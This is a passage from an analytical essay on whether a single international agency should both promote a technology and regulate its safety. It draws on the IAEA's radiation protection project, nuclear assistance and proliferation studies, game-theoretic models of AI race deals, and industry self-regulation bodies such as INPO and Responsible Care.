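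The IAEA was also the main judge of its own project. The nearest thing to an independent check was a series of visits by international experts to 50 of the countries between 1999 and 2003. But the Agency ran these visits, at each country's request, and it designed the scheme that later graded each country from 0 to 3. In 1999 Barretto wrote that about 70% of the participants had reached at least the first milestone, which included a working system for authorising and inspecting sources. The regional table in his article shows such a system in only about half of them. *The IAEA Technical Co-operation Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure* (2003) also gives about half for September 2001, and the share in 2004 was little higher, although many new countries had joined by then. The grades measure laws, institutions and monitoring, not whether fewer patients received wrong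 doses or fewer sources went missing. The IAEA's accounts also do not compare the participants with similar countries outside the project.

Even so, the original 52 countries had inadequate systems in 1993, and Mrabit and colleagues report that about ten years later the vast majority had reached the first two milestones. (If that is right, few of the 35 countries that joined later can have reached them.) Some of the 52 would have passed radiation laws anyway, particularly new states replacing Soviet institutions. But advisory teams had earlier made the same kind of recommendations to most of the 52 with little effect, so the new approach probably deserves much of the credit.

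### One request for a radiotherapy source

The new approach gave governments a reason to act. The IAEA Bulletin opens with a new radiotherapy centre at Gezira in Sudan, and notes that such a centre usually treats its first patient after several years of work by the country and the Agency. Under the rules, a request from a hospital like this goes roughly as follows.

1. The government asks the Agency for help in obtaining a cobalt-60 source, which gives off gamma rays that destroy tumours. It describes the planned centre and the safety standards it proposes to apply.
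2. The Agency looks at the country as well as the hospital. Its "Conditions for Assistance", introduced with the Model Project, allow it to approve the purchase of a source only if the country can already show an adequate level of safety for that technology. The government can invite a review mission of four to six experts, who spend several days checking the evidence.
3. If the country falls short, the source waits. The government and the Agency work through the missing parts of the action plan. To save time, they set up dose monitoring for staff while the law is still before parliament, so that treatment can begin soon after it passes.
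4. The state signs an agreement that makes the standards binding on the centre, and the source arrives.
5. Every year the state reports any doses above the limits and any radioactive waste. It must tell the Agency of a major incident, such as a dose above 12 rem (120 millisieverts), within 48 hours of detecting it. A radiotherapy source is powerful enough that the Agency may inspect the centre up to twice a year, and again after a major incident.
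6. If the state breaks the agreement and does not put things right, the Agency can suspend its help or take the source back.

Steps 5 and 6 follow the Statute and the 1960 rules, and the 1976 revision may have changed the details.

The Agency has most influence at the second and third steps, when the government wants something it does not yet have. After delivery, its main sanction is to take cancer treatment away from patients, which its staff would not do lightly. It also has little influence over a government that can afford to buy a source directly from a manufacturer.

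Little of this influence depends on shared experts. At the IAEA, one department manages technical cooperation and another has the radiation safety specialists. The Conditions for Assistance link the two by preventing the Agency from buying a source until the country meets the safety requirements. Two separate agencies could adopt the same rule if the supplier agreed to deliver only to countries the safety body had approved. The advantage of combining them is that a single Director General can impose the rule on a reluctant department. But he can also relax it without outsiders noticing, and he heads an agency whose first objective is to enlarge the use of atomic energy. The Model Project is therefore good evidence that linking help to safety works better than advice alone, but weak evidence that the same people must provide both.

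### Safety know-how that moves only with cooperation

Research on safety know-how gives the defence better support. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states share nuclear safety and security technologies with their rivals, and found that complex know-how moves only where there is close technical cooperation. This is probably because a manual contains only part of what a specialist knows about a complicated safety system. Specialists have to demonstrate the rest in person, and those from rival countries will not do this until they trust each other to keep away from secrets.

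The best-known technology of this kind is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on these locks during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by an American research organisation, concludes from this case that contact between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. Relations between the United States and China fit this pattern too. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China, which had started late and wanted to learn, took up civil nuclear safety with the United States, along with research and power generation, soon after relations opened in the early 1970s.

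Ding's finding implies that an international agency that only issues standards and sends inspectors will pass on the simple parts of safety and little else. The Model Project supports this, because it made progress after Agency staff began to draft laws and train inspectors alongside local officials. But this was close cooperation on safety itself. Ding's finding supports long technical relationships, and promotion is only one way to build them. NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear risks, describes meetings of Chinese and American experts on nuclear security that have continued since 2018 although official engagement has stopped. No promotional programme pays for these meetings, so they show that experts can stay in contact without one, though holding talks is very different from transferring complex technology.

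Close cooperation on safety also spreads other know-how. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded in 1946 that its plan would probably speed up the loss of the American nuclear monopoly, because the United States would have to share its knowledge with the new agency. RAND has the same worry about artificial intelligence, where help that makes a rival's systems safer could also make them more capable. It suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical subjects and talk to China about risk management and incident reporting. If Ding is right, this advice has a drawback, because the subjects that are safe to discuss are also those that transfer the least know-how. The problem hardly arises for radiotherapy, since nobody objects to a hospital becoming better at treating cancer. It is much harder for any technology in which the knowledge that prevents accidents also improves performance.

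### Experts on loan

The pooled-expertise defence assumes that the agency has its own experts, but the IAEA borrows much of its expertise. The IAEA Statute requires the Agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum and allows it to send nationals of any member state to examine a project if the host government agrees. Its radiation protection work from 1989 to 1998 used 2,832 expert missions, lecturers and consultants.

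Critics object that many of these people work at home for atomic energy commissions, ministries or companies that want the use of nuclear technology to grow. The Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions and forbids members to influence them, but an expert on a two-week mission can know what his employer would like him to report without being told. The Model Project's results show that about a third of the participating countries had no effectively independent regulator, so a radiation safety expert from one of them might well work for a body that uses or promotes the technology.

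A defender can reply that an expert from one country rarely gains from a lenient report on another country's hospital, and that excluding everyone whose employer promotes the technology would rule out many of the people who know the equipment best. This reply is fair for radiotherapy but less convincing for reactors, where the expert's government may hope to sell one to the country under review. An agency could, with little effort, publish each expert's employer and keep experts away from projects in which that employer has an interest.

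Borrowing also weakens the staffing argument, because if most experts belong to national institutions, an agency that only did safety could borrow them too. International bodies already pool experts without sharing a mandate. Six organisations, including the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organisation and the Food and Agriculture Organization, jointly sponsored the 1996 radiation standards that the Model Project used. Under the IAEA's 1960 rules, its basic standards were to follow, as far as possible, the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body. The nuclear industry's peer review bodies also pool experts.

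These examples mostly concern writing standards, which a committee can do in a few meetings a year. The Model Project needed managers in five regions who stayed with the same countries for years, and sometimes had to start again after a change of government. Several organisations might find it much harder to share that kind of work.

### How to measure the overlap

Somebody designing an agency can find out how much the two jobs really share, and the simplest place to begin is with staff time. Let *sᵢ* be the share of the year that person *i* spends on safety and *pᵢ* the share spent on promotion. The overlap is then

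Σ min(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*) / Σ *sᵢ*

It is 0 if nobody does both jobs, and 1 if everybody who does safety work gives at least as much time to promotion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, an agency has 100 experts, of whom 60 only promote, 30 only do safety work and 10 divide their time equally. Safety work takes 35 years of staff time, five of which come from people who spend as much time on promotion, so the overlap is 5/35, or 14%. Splitting this agency would disrupt the work of ten people. Now suppose the same 35 years came from 70 people who divide their time equally, while the other 30 only promote. The overlap would be 100%, and a split would force those 70 people to choose one job or require the new agencies to hire and train replacements.

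Time records don't show the knowledge that people bring from earlier jobs. A reactor reviewer who spent ten years designing cooling systems is recorded only as a safety specialist, although her value comes from her design experience. The agency's designer should also ask where safety staff gained the knowledge they use and how quickly it goes out of date. If they gained most of it in industry or at universities, a safety-only agency can hire the same people. If they gained it on the agency's own assistance projects, a split would end that way of learning it.

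The agency could test the consultants' claim that a policing body will not know enough by planting faults in a hospital plan or reactor design and giving it to two teams, only one of which has experience of assistance projects. It could then compare the faults each team finds. It should also compare how serious each team says the faults are, because people who have spent years helping such projects may notice more faults but describe them as less serious.

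Testing the claim that inspection "would neither attract nor hold" good scientists requires comparing agencies that also promote the technology with agencies that don't. The useful figures are how long safety posts stay empty, how many qualified people apply, and how many staff leave within five years. Pay has to be similar, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences in salary.

A designer should take all these measurements separately for each kind of work, because an average over the whole agency could hide differences between them. The overlap in experts is probably high in radiotherapy and low in energy planning. If the measurements confirm this, the agency could keep the two jobs together in medicine and move its reactor reviewers out of the organisation that helps countries plan reactors.

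## Do benefits bring states in, and do they behave more safely?

The argument that benefits bring states under safety rules concerns both why states join and what they do afterwards. Evidence that states want the benefits does not show that the benefits improve safety.

### Why states belong to the IAEA

Hibbs judges that technical cooperation is the main reason the great majority of member states belong to the Agency. This is one experienced observer's opinion, but the membership figures fit it. The Agency had 168 members in 2017, when Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted only 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes. The most obvious thing the Agency could offer the others was help with medicine, farming and water.

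The help also reaches nearly every state. The share receiving it rose from 20% in 1980 to almost 100% in 1990, by which time developed countries were receiving it too. A benefit that every state gets is a good reason to join, but it does not reward anything a state does after joining. Hibbs adds that most of the assistance goes to moderately developed countries, and that the least developed members keep objecting to this. If the poorest countries have the weakest regulators, which seems likely, the assistance is not going where it would do the most for safety.

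The budgets since 1970 give an idea of what states gained from the compromise that tied growth in assistance money to growth in safeguards money.

| Year | Safeguards | Technical cooperation | Cooperation money per unit of safeguards money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $1.2 million | $5 million | 4.2 |
| 1994 | $100 million | $50 million | 0.5 |
| 2017 | €135 million | €90 million | 0.7 |
| 2026 | €171 million | €129 million | 0.8 |

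The first three rows are Hibbs's approximate figures, and the last comes from the Agency's budget. The 2026 figure for cooperation covers all expected project money, which may include more than the fund Hibbs describes. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

The safeguards and assistance budgets rose together, but by 1994 safeguards money had grown more than eightyfold and assistance money only tenfold. The states that wanted assistance still got enough to keep accepting a regular budget in which inspections took the largest share. Some participants thought the compromise cynical. It was a trade between groups of states over who would pay for what, and no government promised in return to run its plants more safely.

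Some states have stayed in the Agency for reasons other than its benefits. Those with nuclear weapons or advanced nuclear industries care mainly about non-proliferation and security, according to Hibbs. In 1979 the Board began requiring every recipient to sign an agreement that its projects were peaceful, and a few states gave up future assistance on principle. Assistance can't have kept those states in the Agency, and their refusal suggests that a condition can put off some of the states an agency hoped to influence. Benefits also failed to keep North Korea, which left the Agency in 1994 during a dispute over inspections.

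### What membership asks of a state

Joining the IAEA commits a state to very little on safety, because the Agency's safety standards bind only the projects it assists. Hibbs recounts that the founders expected the Agency to inspect installations against these standards, much as it inspects for safeguards, but it had no treaty to back this up and abandoned the aim in the 1970s. From the 1960s its staff also tried to make the standards legally binding, though the Board never agreed. After the Fukushima accident, the staff proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal.

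Governments resisted for reasons besides convenience. A binding global minimum might be difficult to raise later, and a multilateral regulator might blur the principle that each state is responsible for its own plants. But the Agency had about 150 members when its staff made the Fukushima proposal, and decades of assistance had not persuaded them to accept even the modest duty of receiving visitors.

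States receive no equipment or money for joining the Convention on Nuclear Safety, yet nearly every state with a power reactor has joined. Iran was the exception for more than a decade after its Bushehr plant started up in 2011, even though it was an IAEA member and had received the agency's assistance for years. This counts against the membership defence, because states accepted safety obligations without being offered a benefit.

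A defender can answer that the convention was easy to join because it requires so little. Its parties gave the IAEA no authority to make rules or verify that states follow them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem about treaties in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. They argued that states comply with most treaties largely because most treaties are shallow, and that deeper ones need stronger enforcement.

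Suppose 50 states sign a treaty requiring yearly reactor inspections, and 46 of them already inspect every year. If the treaty leads two of the other four to start, 48 of the 50 comply. That is a 96% compliance rate, but the treaty has changed the behavior of only two states.

Wide membership tends to weaken the rules, because negotiators who want every state to sign have to write rules that the least willing state can accept. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argues that a group can reach deeper cooperation if it starts with a few committed states and admits others later. Benefits that go to every member work against this strategy, since they give the least committed states a reason to join early, and once they join they can vote on the rules.

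Downs and his colleagues were disputing *On Compliance* (1993), in which Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep their promises. On their account, when states fail, it is often because the treaty is ambiguous, change takes time, or the government lacks the staff, money or technical skill to comply. Training and equipment might help a radiation regulator with three inspectors far more than threats would. If Chayes and Chayes are right, an agency that gives assistance is also enforcing its standards in the most useful way available.

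The Model Project on radiation protection gives some support to both sides. Its participants did better at passing laws than at inspecting, as we would expect if they lacked capacity. However, many countries made real progress only when the Agency tied assistance to an action plan and to safety conditions. Because the project increased assistance and added conditions at the same time, its results cannot separate the two effects, but they make it unlikely that weak capacity was the only problem.

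Assistance can also raise the total risk while lowering the risk at each facility. Suppose a country has ten radiotherapy centres, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and assistance halves that risk but helps the country expand to 30 centres. Expected accidents rise from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. The country would almost certainly be right to accept this, because three times as many centres can treat far more patients. Neighbouring countries might judge differently if the facilities were power reactors, because a reactor accident can harm people across borders.

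### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The membership defence relies on an exchange in which states receive help and give something up. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a working paper they call preliminary, Stafford and Trager use a mathematical model to examine when such an exchange can last without a higher authority to enforce it. They were studying competition over AI and used the bargain behind the NPT as their precedent.

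In the model, two countries are working towards a breakthrough that will give a lasting advantage to whichever makes it first. One, the leader, starts ahead. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take. The game goes in rounds.

1. Each country decides whether to pay for research.
2. A country that does research may make an ordinary discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both countries.
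3. Both countries learn whether the latest discovery was the breakthrough. If it was, the contest ends, with the winner gaining and the loser losing in every later round.
4. If the contest goes on, the country that is ahead may give some of its knowledge to the other.

Ordinary discoveries are useful in themselves. The two countries split the value of discoveries they both know, and the leading country keeps the full value of those only it knows.

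Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader shares one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently, and the prospect of that race gives both a reason to keep the deal. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying to invent it, and both have fewer accidents.

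Whether they will agree depends on the size of the gap, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the breakthrough is worth 100 points to whichever country makes it first. In a race, each country loses 10 points to the laggard's accidents. The laggard also spends 10 on research and makes ordinary discoveries worth 25 to it, so racing is worth 5 to it even with no chance of winning. Under a deal, the leader is sure to get the 100 but loses 25 by sharing, while the laggard receives technology worth 35. The example leaves out the leader's own research costs and accidents because they are the same in both cases.

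| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's points: race or deal | Laggard's points: race or deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 40% | 50 or 75 | 45 or 35 | Laggard prefers to race |
| 2 steps | 25% | 65 or 75 | 30 or 35 | Both accept the deal |
| 3 steps | 10% | 80 or 75 | 15 or 35 | Leader prefers to race |

When the laggard is close behind, its chance of winning is worth more than the technology on offer. When it is far behind, the leader is so likely to win that it has no reason to share. Stafford and Trager found the same pattern in one high-stakes case they computed from their full model, where a deal was possible only at a gap of two discoveries. When the penalty for losing was smaller, no deal was possible at any gap because the leader had too little to fear. Likewise, in the example, the leader refuses at every gap if the prize is worth 30 instead of 100.

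The gap does not always rule out a deal in this way. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up research even when the leader shares nothing. If accidents are costly enough, the leader may share with a laggard that has no hope of catching up, to stop it from experimenting.

Paying the laggard to stay out, which seems simpler than teaching it, does not prevent a race in the example. At a gap of two steps, the leader would give up to 35 points to avoid a race and the laggard would want at least 30, so a payment between the two would suit both. But if the leader pays in advance, the laggard can take the money and race. If the leader pays at the end of a year in which the laggard did no research, the gap has grown to three steps. The leader would then lose only 20 points in a race, so it will pay no more than that. The laggard can foresee this, so it races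 from the start.

Sharing avoids the difficulty by keeping the gap at two steps, so the laggard can still threaten to race and the leader has the same reason to honour the deal every year. Stafford and Trager found that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In other cases, payment works but sharing does not.

### How well the model fits the nuclear bargain

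Stafford and Trager argue that the NPT followed this logic. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology, but states without the weapons objected to a treaty that permanently divided the world into two classes. In 1958 American intelligence had judged several of these states capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then added an article requiring that inspections not hamper economic development, and another committing parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. The UN General Assembly approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

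The political scientist Dane Swango disputes this history. Stafford and Trager report his argument that the United States did not mean to commit itself to assistance when it accepted the treaty, and that it kept helping some states that stayed outside. But they also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that some states joined the NPT because they wanted civilian technology. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most large suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Both scholars may be right, since suppliers can later use assistance as an inducement even if the treaty's drafters had no such plan.

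The model fits safety standards much less closely. The laggard in the model gives up a dangerous kind of research, whereas a state that accepts safety standards keeps the technology and promises to run it carefully. Stafford and Trager also assume that knowledge passed on by the leader carries no accident risk, because the leader has already tested it. This may be reasonable for a design flaw that the leader has found and fixed, but a proven reactor can still have an accident if its new operators skip maintenance. The model therefore explains how benefits might persuade a state to show restraint, but it assumes that states will use shared technology more safely, which the membership defence needs to establish.

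It also has only two players, who can retaliate against each other directly. Cheating is harder to deter in an agency with more than 180 members. If one recipient breaks its safety promises, the others have little reason to end an arrangement that serves them well, and no leader would start a race over an unreported radiation dose.

Stafford and Trager considered what happens if one side cannot tell whether the other is keeping its word. In one version of their model, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would reveal it. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it transfers one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule instead. Deals could still hold in both versions, but only under some conditions. Under the fixed schedule, an honest but unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over, and the laggard will take this for cheating.

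*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less encouraging about slow detection. In its model, two rival firms keep AI development to a safe pace because each expects the other to start racing if it discovers a breach. By the time a breach is detected, the firm that cheated has built a lasting lead. If the safe pace is half of full speed and detection takes six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the risk of catastrophe is high enough, firms keep to the safe pace however slow detection is, and when it is low enough they never do. At risk levels in between, whether they keep to it depends on how long detection takes. For an agency offering benefits, the value of the bargain may therefore depend on how quickly its inspectors notice a breach as well as on how much help it gives.

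### Whether assistance spread the bomb

If benefits give states the means to do what the agency exists to prevent, that damages the membership defence more than weak results would. The evidence on this concerns weapons, so it bears on combining promotion with safeguards, but it is the largest body of statistical work on how nuclear assistance affects the states that receive it.

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) studied agreements under which one country helps another with peaceful nuclear technology. It found that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help was apparently harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) studied the IAEA's own programme, which earlier studies had left out although it is the most widely available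 source of assistance. According to Miller's summary, it found that states receiving the Agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle are more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, the two steps that can also produce material for a bomb.

These are associations, and the cause could run the other way, since a government considering a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first. Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a separate study by Fuhrmann of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found very little sign that non-proliferation norms guided suppliers, who used assistance largely to strengthen their relationships with particular countries. If suppliers favour allies with dangerous neighbours, the threat from those neighbours may explain some of the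 allies' interest in weapons.

The 2009 article led to a published exchange, *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Matthew Kroenig's research ties proliferation to sensitive assistance in particular, a narrower category than Fuhrmann's. Hymans (2011) went further and argued that civil cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' weapons capacities. Stafford and Trager cite another of Fuhrmann's findings, that joining the NPT lowers the chance that a state will start a weapons programme. If both of his results are sound, civil help raises that chance and membership lowers it, so an agency that uses help to win members has to ask which effect is larger.

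Miller's counts are the most useful check on the alarming reading, although he studied power programmes rather than assistance. From 1945 to 2009, 28 countries built or ran power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 that did pursue them after 1954, seven had no power programme when they began and five started one only afterwards. In the other five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), the power programme came first. Of these, only Argentina had an operating reactor before it turned to weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted them. Miller found no significant difference between countries with and without power programmes in how likely they were to seek a bomb. With only 17 cases, however, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate effect.

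Miller's explanation gives the membership defence some support. A country with a power programme is easier to watch, because it buys equipment abroad, employs scientists whom intelligence agencies can identify, and usually has to accept safeguards. Sanctions also hurt it more, because most power reactors need fuel that only 12 countries make. Since 1992 the main suppliers have expected a customer to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Governments that wanted to keep their nuclear work secret have often done without a power programme. Iraq acquired enrichment technology in the 1980s largely unnoticed, partly because American analysts expected it to start with a large foreign reactor.

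In these cases, though, suppliers have leverage because states depend on them for reactor fuel and parts. The IAEA sells neither and can withdraw only its own projects, as its members considered doing during a dispute over Iran's access to assistance for the Arak reactor. Apart from Fuhrmann's broad result, the studies that find danger find most of it in the fuel cycle. An agency could therefore offer radiotherapy and crop research to everyone and be much stricter about enrichment. It would lose few members, because most have no fuel cycle to develop.

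### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of whether an agency needs to offer large benefits to achieve near-universal membership. It has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties, more than the IAEA has members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague carries out its inspections. Article X of the treaty provides for assistance and protection if another country attacks or threatens a member with chemical weapons, and Article XI encourages trade and scientific exchange in chemistry for peaceful purposes. The organisation runs training courses and supports laboratories, but these activities make up a much smaller share of its work than technical cooperation does of the IAEA's.

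Since 2000 the convention has also barred its members from trading with non-members in listed chemicals that have commercial uses but could contribute to weapons. This gave countries with chemical industries a commercial reason to join, at no cost to the organisation and without requiring it to promote chemistry. Nuclear suppliers did something similar when they made exports conditional on safeguards. In both cases governments created the incentive through their trade rules, so the inspecting body did not have to provide any benefits itself.

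Other differences between the treaties make the comparison less damaging to the IAEA's defenders. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that the chemical and biological treaties were easier to agree because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had. The chemical ban also applies to every member, whereas the NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them, and the rest wanted compensation. Safety rules are more like the chemical ban, since a radiation limit applies equally to a French hospital and a Sudanese one. An agency that did only safety work should therefore need smaller inducements than the NPT did, although poorer members might still need help to meet the rules.

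Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but here too not all members have complied. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later held its air force responsible for further chemical attacks.

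## Does an industry that wants to grow need a strict safety body?

The third defence of the mixed mandate relies on public pressure, rather than the trade restrictions that governments can use to punish states outside a treaty. If an accident at one reactor turns people against all reactors, an agency that wants nuclear power to grow should want every plant to be safe, including those in countries that care little about safety.

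### The argument in the words of IAEA directors general

Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, made this case five weeks after the Chernobyl accident. He told a nuclear industry conference that Finland and the Netherlands had been close to approving new plants in March 1986, and that both had since put off the decision. Blix (1986) also said, in *The post-Chernobyl outlook for nuclear power*, that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators adopted new safety measures, incidents became rarer and plants ran more reliably. "Good safety and good economics thus go hand in hand," he concluded. He later shortened the argument to a phrase the industry still repeats, that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere.

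In September 2011, six months after Fukushima, Yukiya Amano, the second Director General after Blix, acknowledged that the disaster had "damaged confidence in nuclear power". Rafael Grossi made a more commercial version of the argument to an industry forum in 2021. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* (2021), he said new reactor designs would have no "marketability" without safety standards, though he added that the Agency's staff "are not selling anything". His version is weaker than Blix's because a standard makes a reactor easier to sell if buyers trust it, and they may trust one that is too lax.

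### What accidents cost the nuclear industry

Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, tested whether accidents slow reactor construction, using data on new reactor capacity in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She studied three accidents: Lucens (a small Swiss reactor, 1969), Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Only Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, and in some regions the effect wore off after 10 to 30 years. Countries that were already building reactors tended to go on building them, and rising energy use led to more construction. The published version, Csereklyei (2014), reached the same conclusion about the worldwide effects.

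The effect of Three Mile Island is harder to judge because construction starts had been falling since 1977. Blix thought that the accident had slowed growth but that the recession had mattered more. Csereklyei's data leave out reactors that companies abandoned half-built after the accident, so they probably understate the damage to the industry in the United States, where utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders. Fuhrmann used a different statistical method and found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction.

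Later research on Chernobyl suggests a larger effect, but its estimate is less certain. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, found that the accident slowed the worldwide growth in nuclear plants, mainly through longer construction delays in democracies. *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, an article in the American magazine Reason, reports a preliminary estimate from another version of the study that the world built nearly 400 fewer plants than earlier trends implied. However, plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered a decade before, when orders were still plentiful, so some of those 400 would probably never have been built even without Chernobyl. Blix (1987), in *The Prospects of Nuclear Power in View of Chernobyl*, a lecture in Shanghai, himself tied the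 industry's future to how much energy the world would need.

These studies mostly use data from before Fukushima, but some reactions to that accident were strong. Germany, which had recently extended the lives of its reactors, passed a law to close them all by 2022. In an Italian referendum, 94% of voters rejected new plants. The engineering company Siemens left the nuclear business, and the International Energy Agency halved its forecast of new nuclear capacity by 2035. China paused its programme only briefly. Csereklyei had expected the effects to be strongest near the accident, but Germany is about 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima, so domestic politics seems to matter at least as much as distance.

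The premise is therefore roughly right for the worst accidents, with two complications. Democratic governments slow down more after such accidents, so a promoter in an authoritarian state has less to fear from them. The public reaction to Chernobyl hurt the industry, but the Kellogg paper found that the resulting slowdown also kept older, less safe plants running for longer.

### Hazards that the industry already knew about

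If fear of an accident made promoters strict, we would expect them to have dealt with known hazards, especially while their industry was expanding. Csereklyei's history of the three big accidents describes some cases where they did not.

Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it, but nobody fixed the fault. A similar accident had reportedly happened near Leningrad in 1975, but the authorities did not tell operators elsewhere. The reactors also had no proper containment building, which would have doubled their cost. At Fukushima, engineers worried during construction that the emergency generators stood too low, but the operating company, TEPCO, kept to the American supplier's plans. Before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers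 there asked for similar plants to be warned, but the request got lost in the administration.

These cases do not damage the third defence equally. The American failure was one of communication, and nobody seems to have suppressed the warning to protect the industry. Known disasters are also a biased sample, because a hazard that a promoter quietly removed leaves no accident for historians to study. But the Soviet case is strong evidence against the defence, because a state that was expanding nuclear power left a known fault in place and kept quiet about an earlier accident.

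### Why one company will not do enough

A company can neglect a hazard that could ruin its industry, because it pays for prevention itself but shares the benefits with its competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 companies run similar plants. An accident at one of them would cost its owner $2 billion, the other companies together $10 billion, and people outside the industry $30 billion. An upgrade costs each company $2.5 million a year and reduces its yearly chance of an accident by 0.025 percentage points.

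The upgrade saves its owner an average of $0.5 million a year, so no company buys it alone. It also saves the other companies a total of $2.5 million, so it is worth $3 million a year to the industry. A body that represents all 20 companies would therefore want them all to upgrade. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that companies have a reason to free ride when the whole industry bears the cost of a failure.

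This is the best form of the third defence, because an agency that promotes the whole technology cares about losses that a single operator ignores. But it still ignores some losses. The upgrade is worth $10.5 million when harm to outsiders is counted. If it cost each company $8 million a year, the public would still want it, but a body that cared only about the industry would oppose it.

### The American operators' institute

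American utilities acted on this reasoning nine months after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) takes the remark from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the institute.

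About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and reviewing records. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but chief executives hear how their plants compare at a closed annual meeting in front of their peers. The utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company can pay more for a weak plant before any accident happens.

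INPO can also go to the government. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's best-known intervention concerned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the commission shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the owner's chairman and president left within months.

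Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. King and Lenox think INPO worked because there were few companies, price regulation limited competition between them, and a public regulator was ready to punish offenders.

INPO's success is weak evidence for a mixed mandate, because INPO does not promote nuclear power. The utilities wanted growth, or at least survival, and their shared risk persuaded them to pay for a strict safety body, but they lobby through a separate trade association.

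After Chernobyl, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It also sends teams of operators to review each other's plants and keeps their reports confidential. But no regulator has authority over all its members, so it relies much more on persuasion. TEPCO belonged to WANO when the tsunami struck Fukushima. Afterwards the members agreed to more frequent reviews.

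### The chemical industry's programme

The American chemical industry had the same motive as the nuclear utilities. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash has observed that trade associations tend to write environmental codes in industries that the public already considers dangerous or untrustworthy.

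The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association did not check their reports or expel anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's total releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, with the releases expected from a plant of that size in the same business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the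 safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up improvement.

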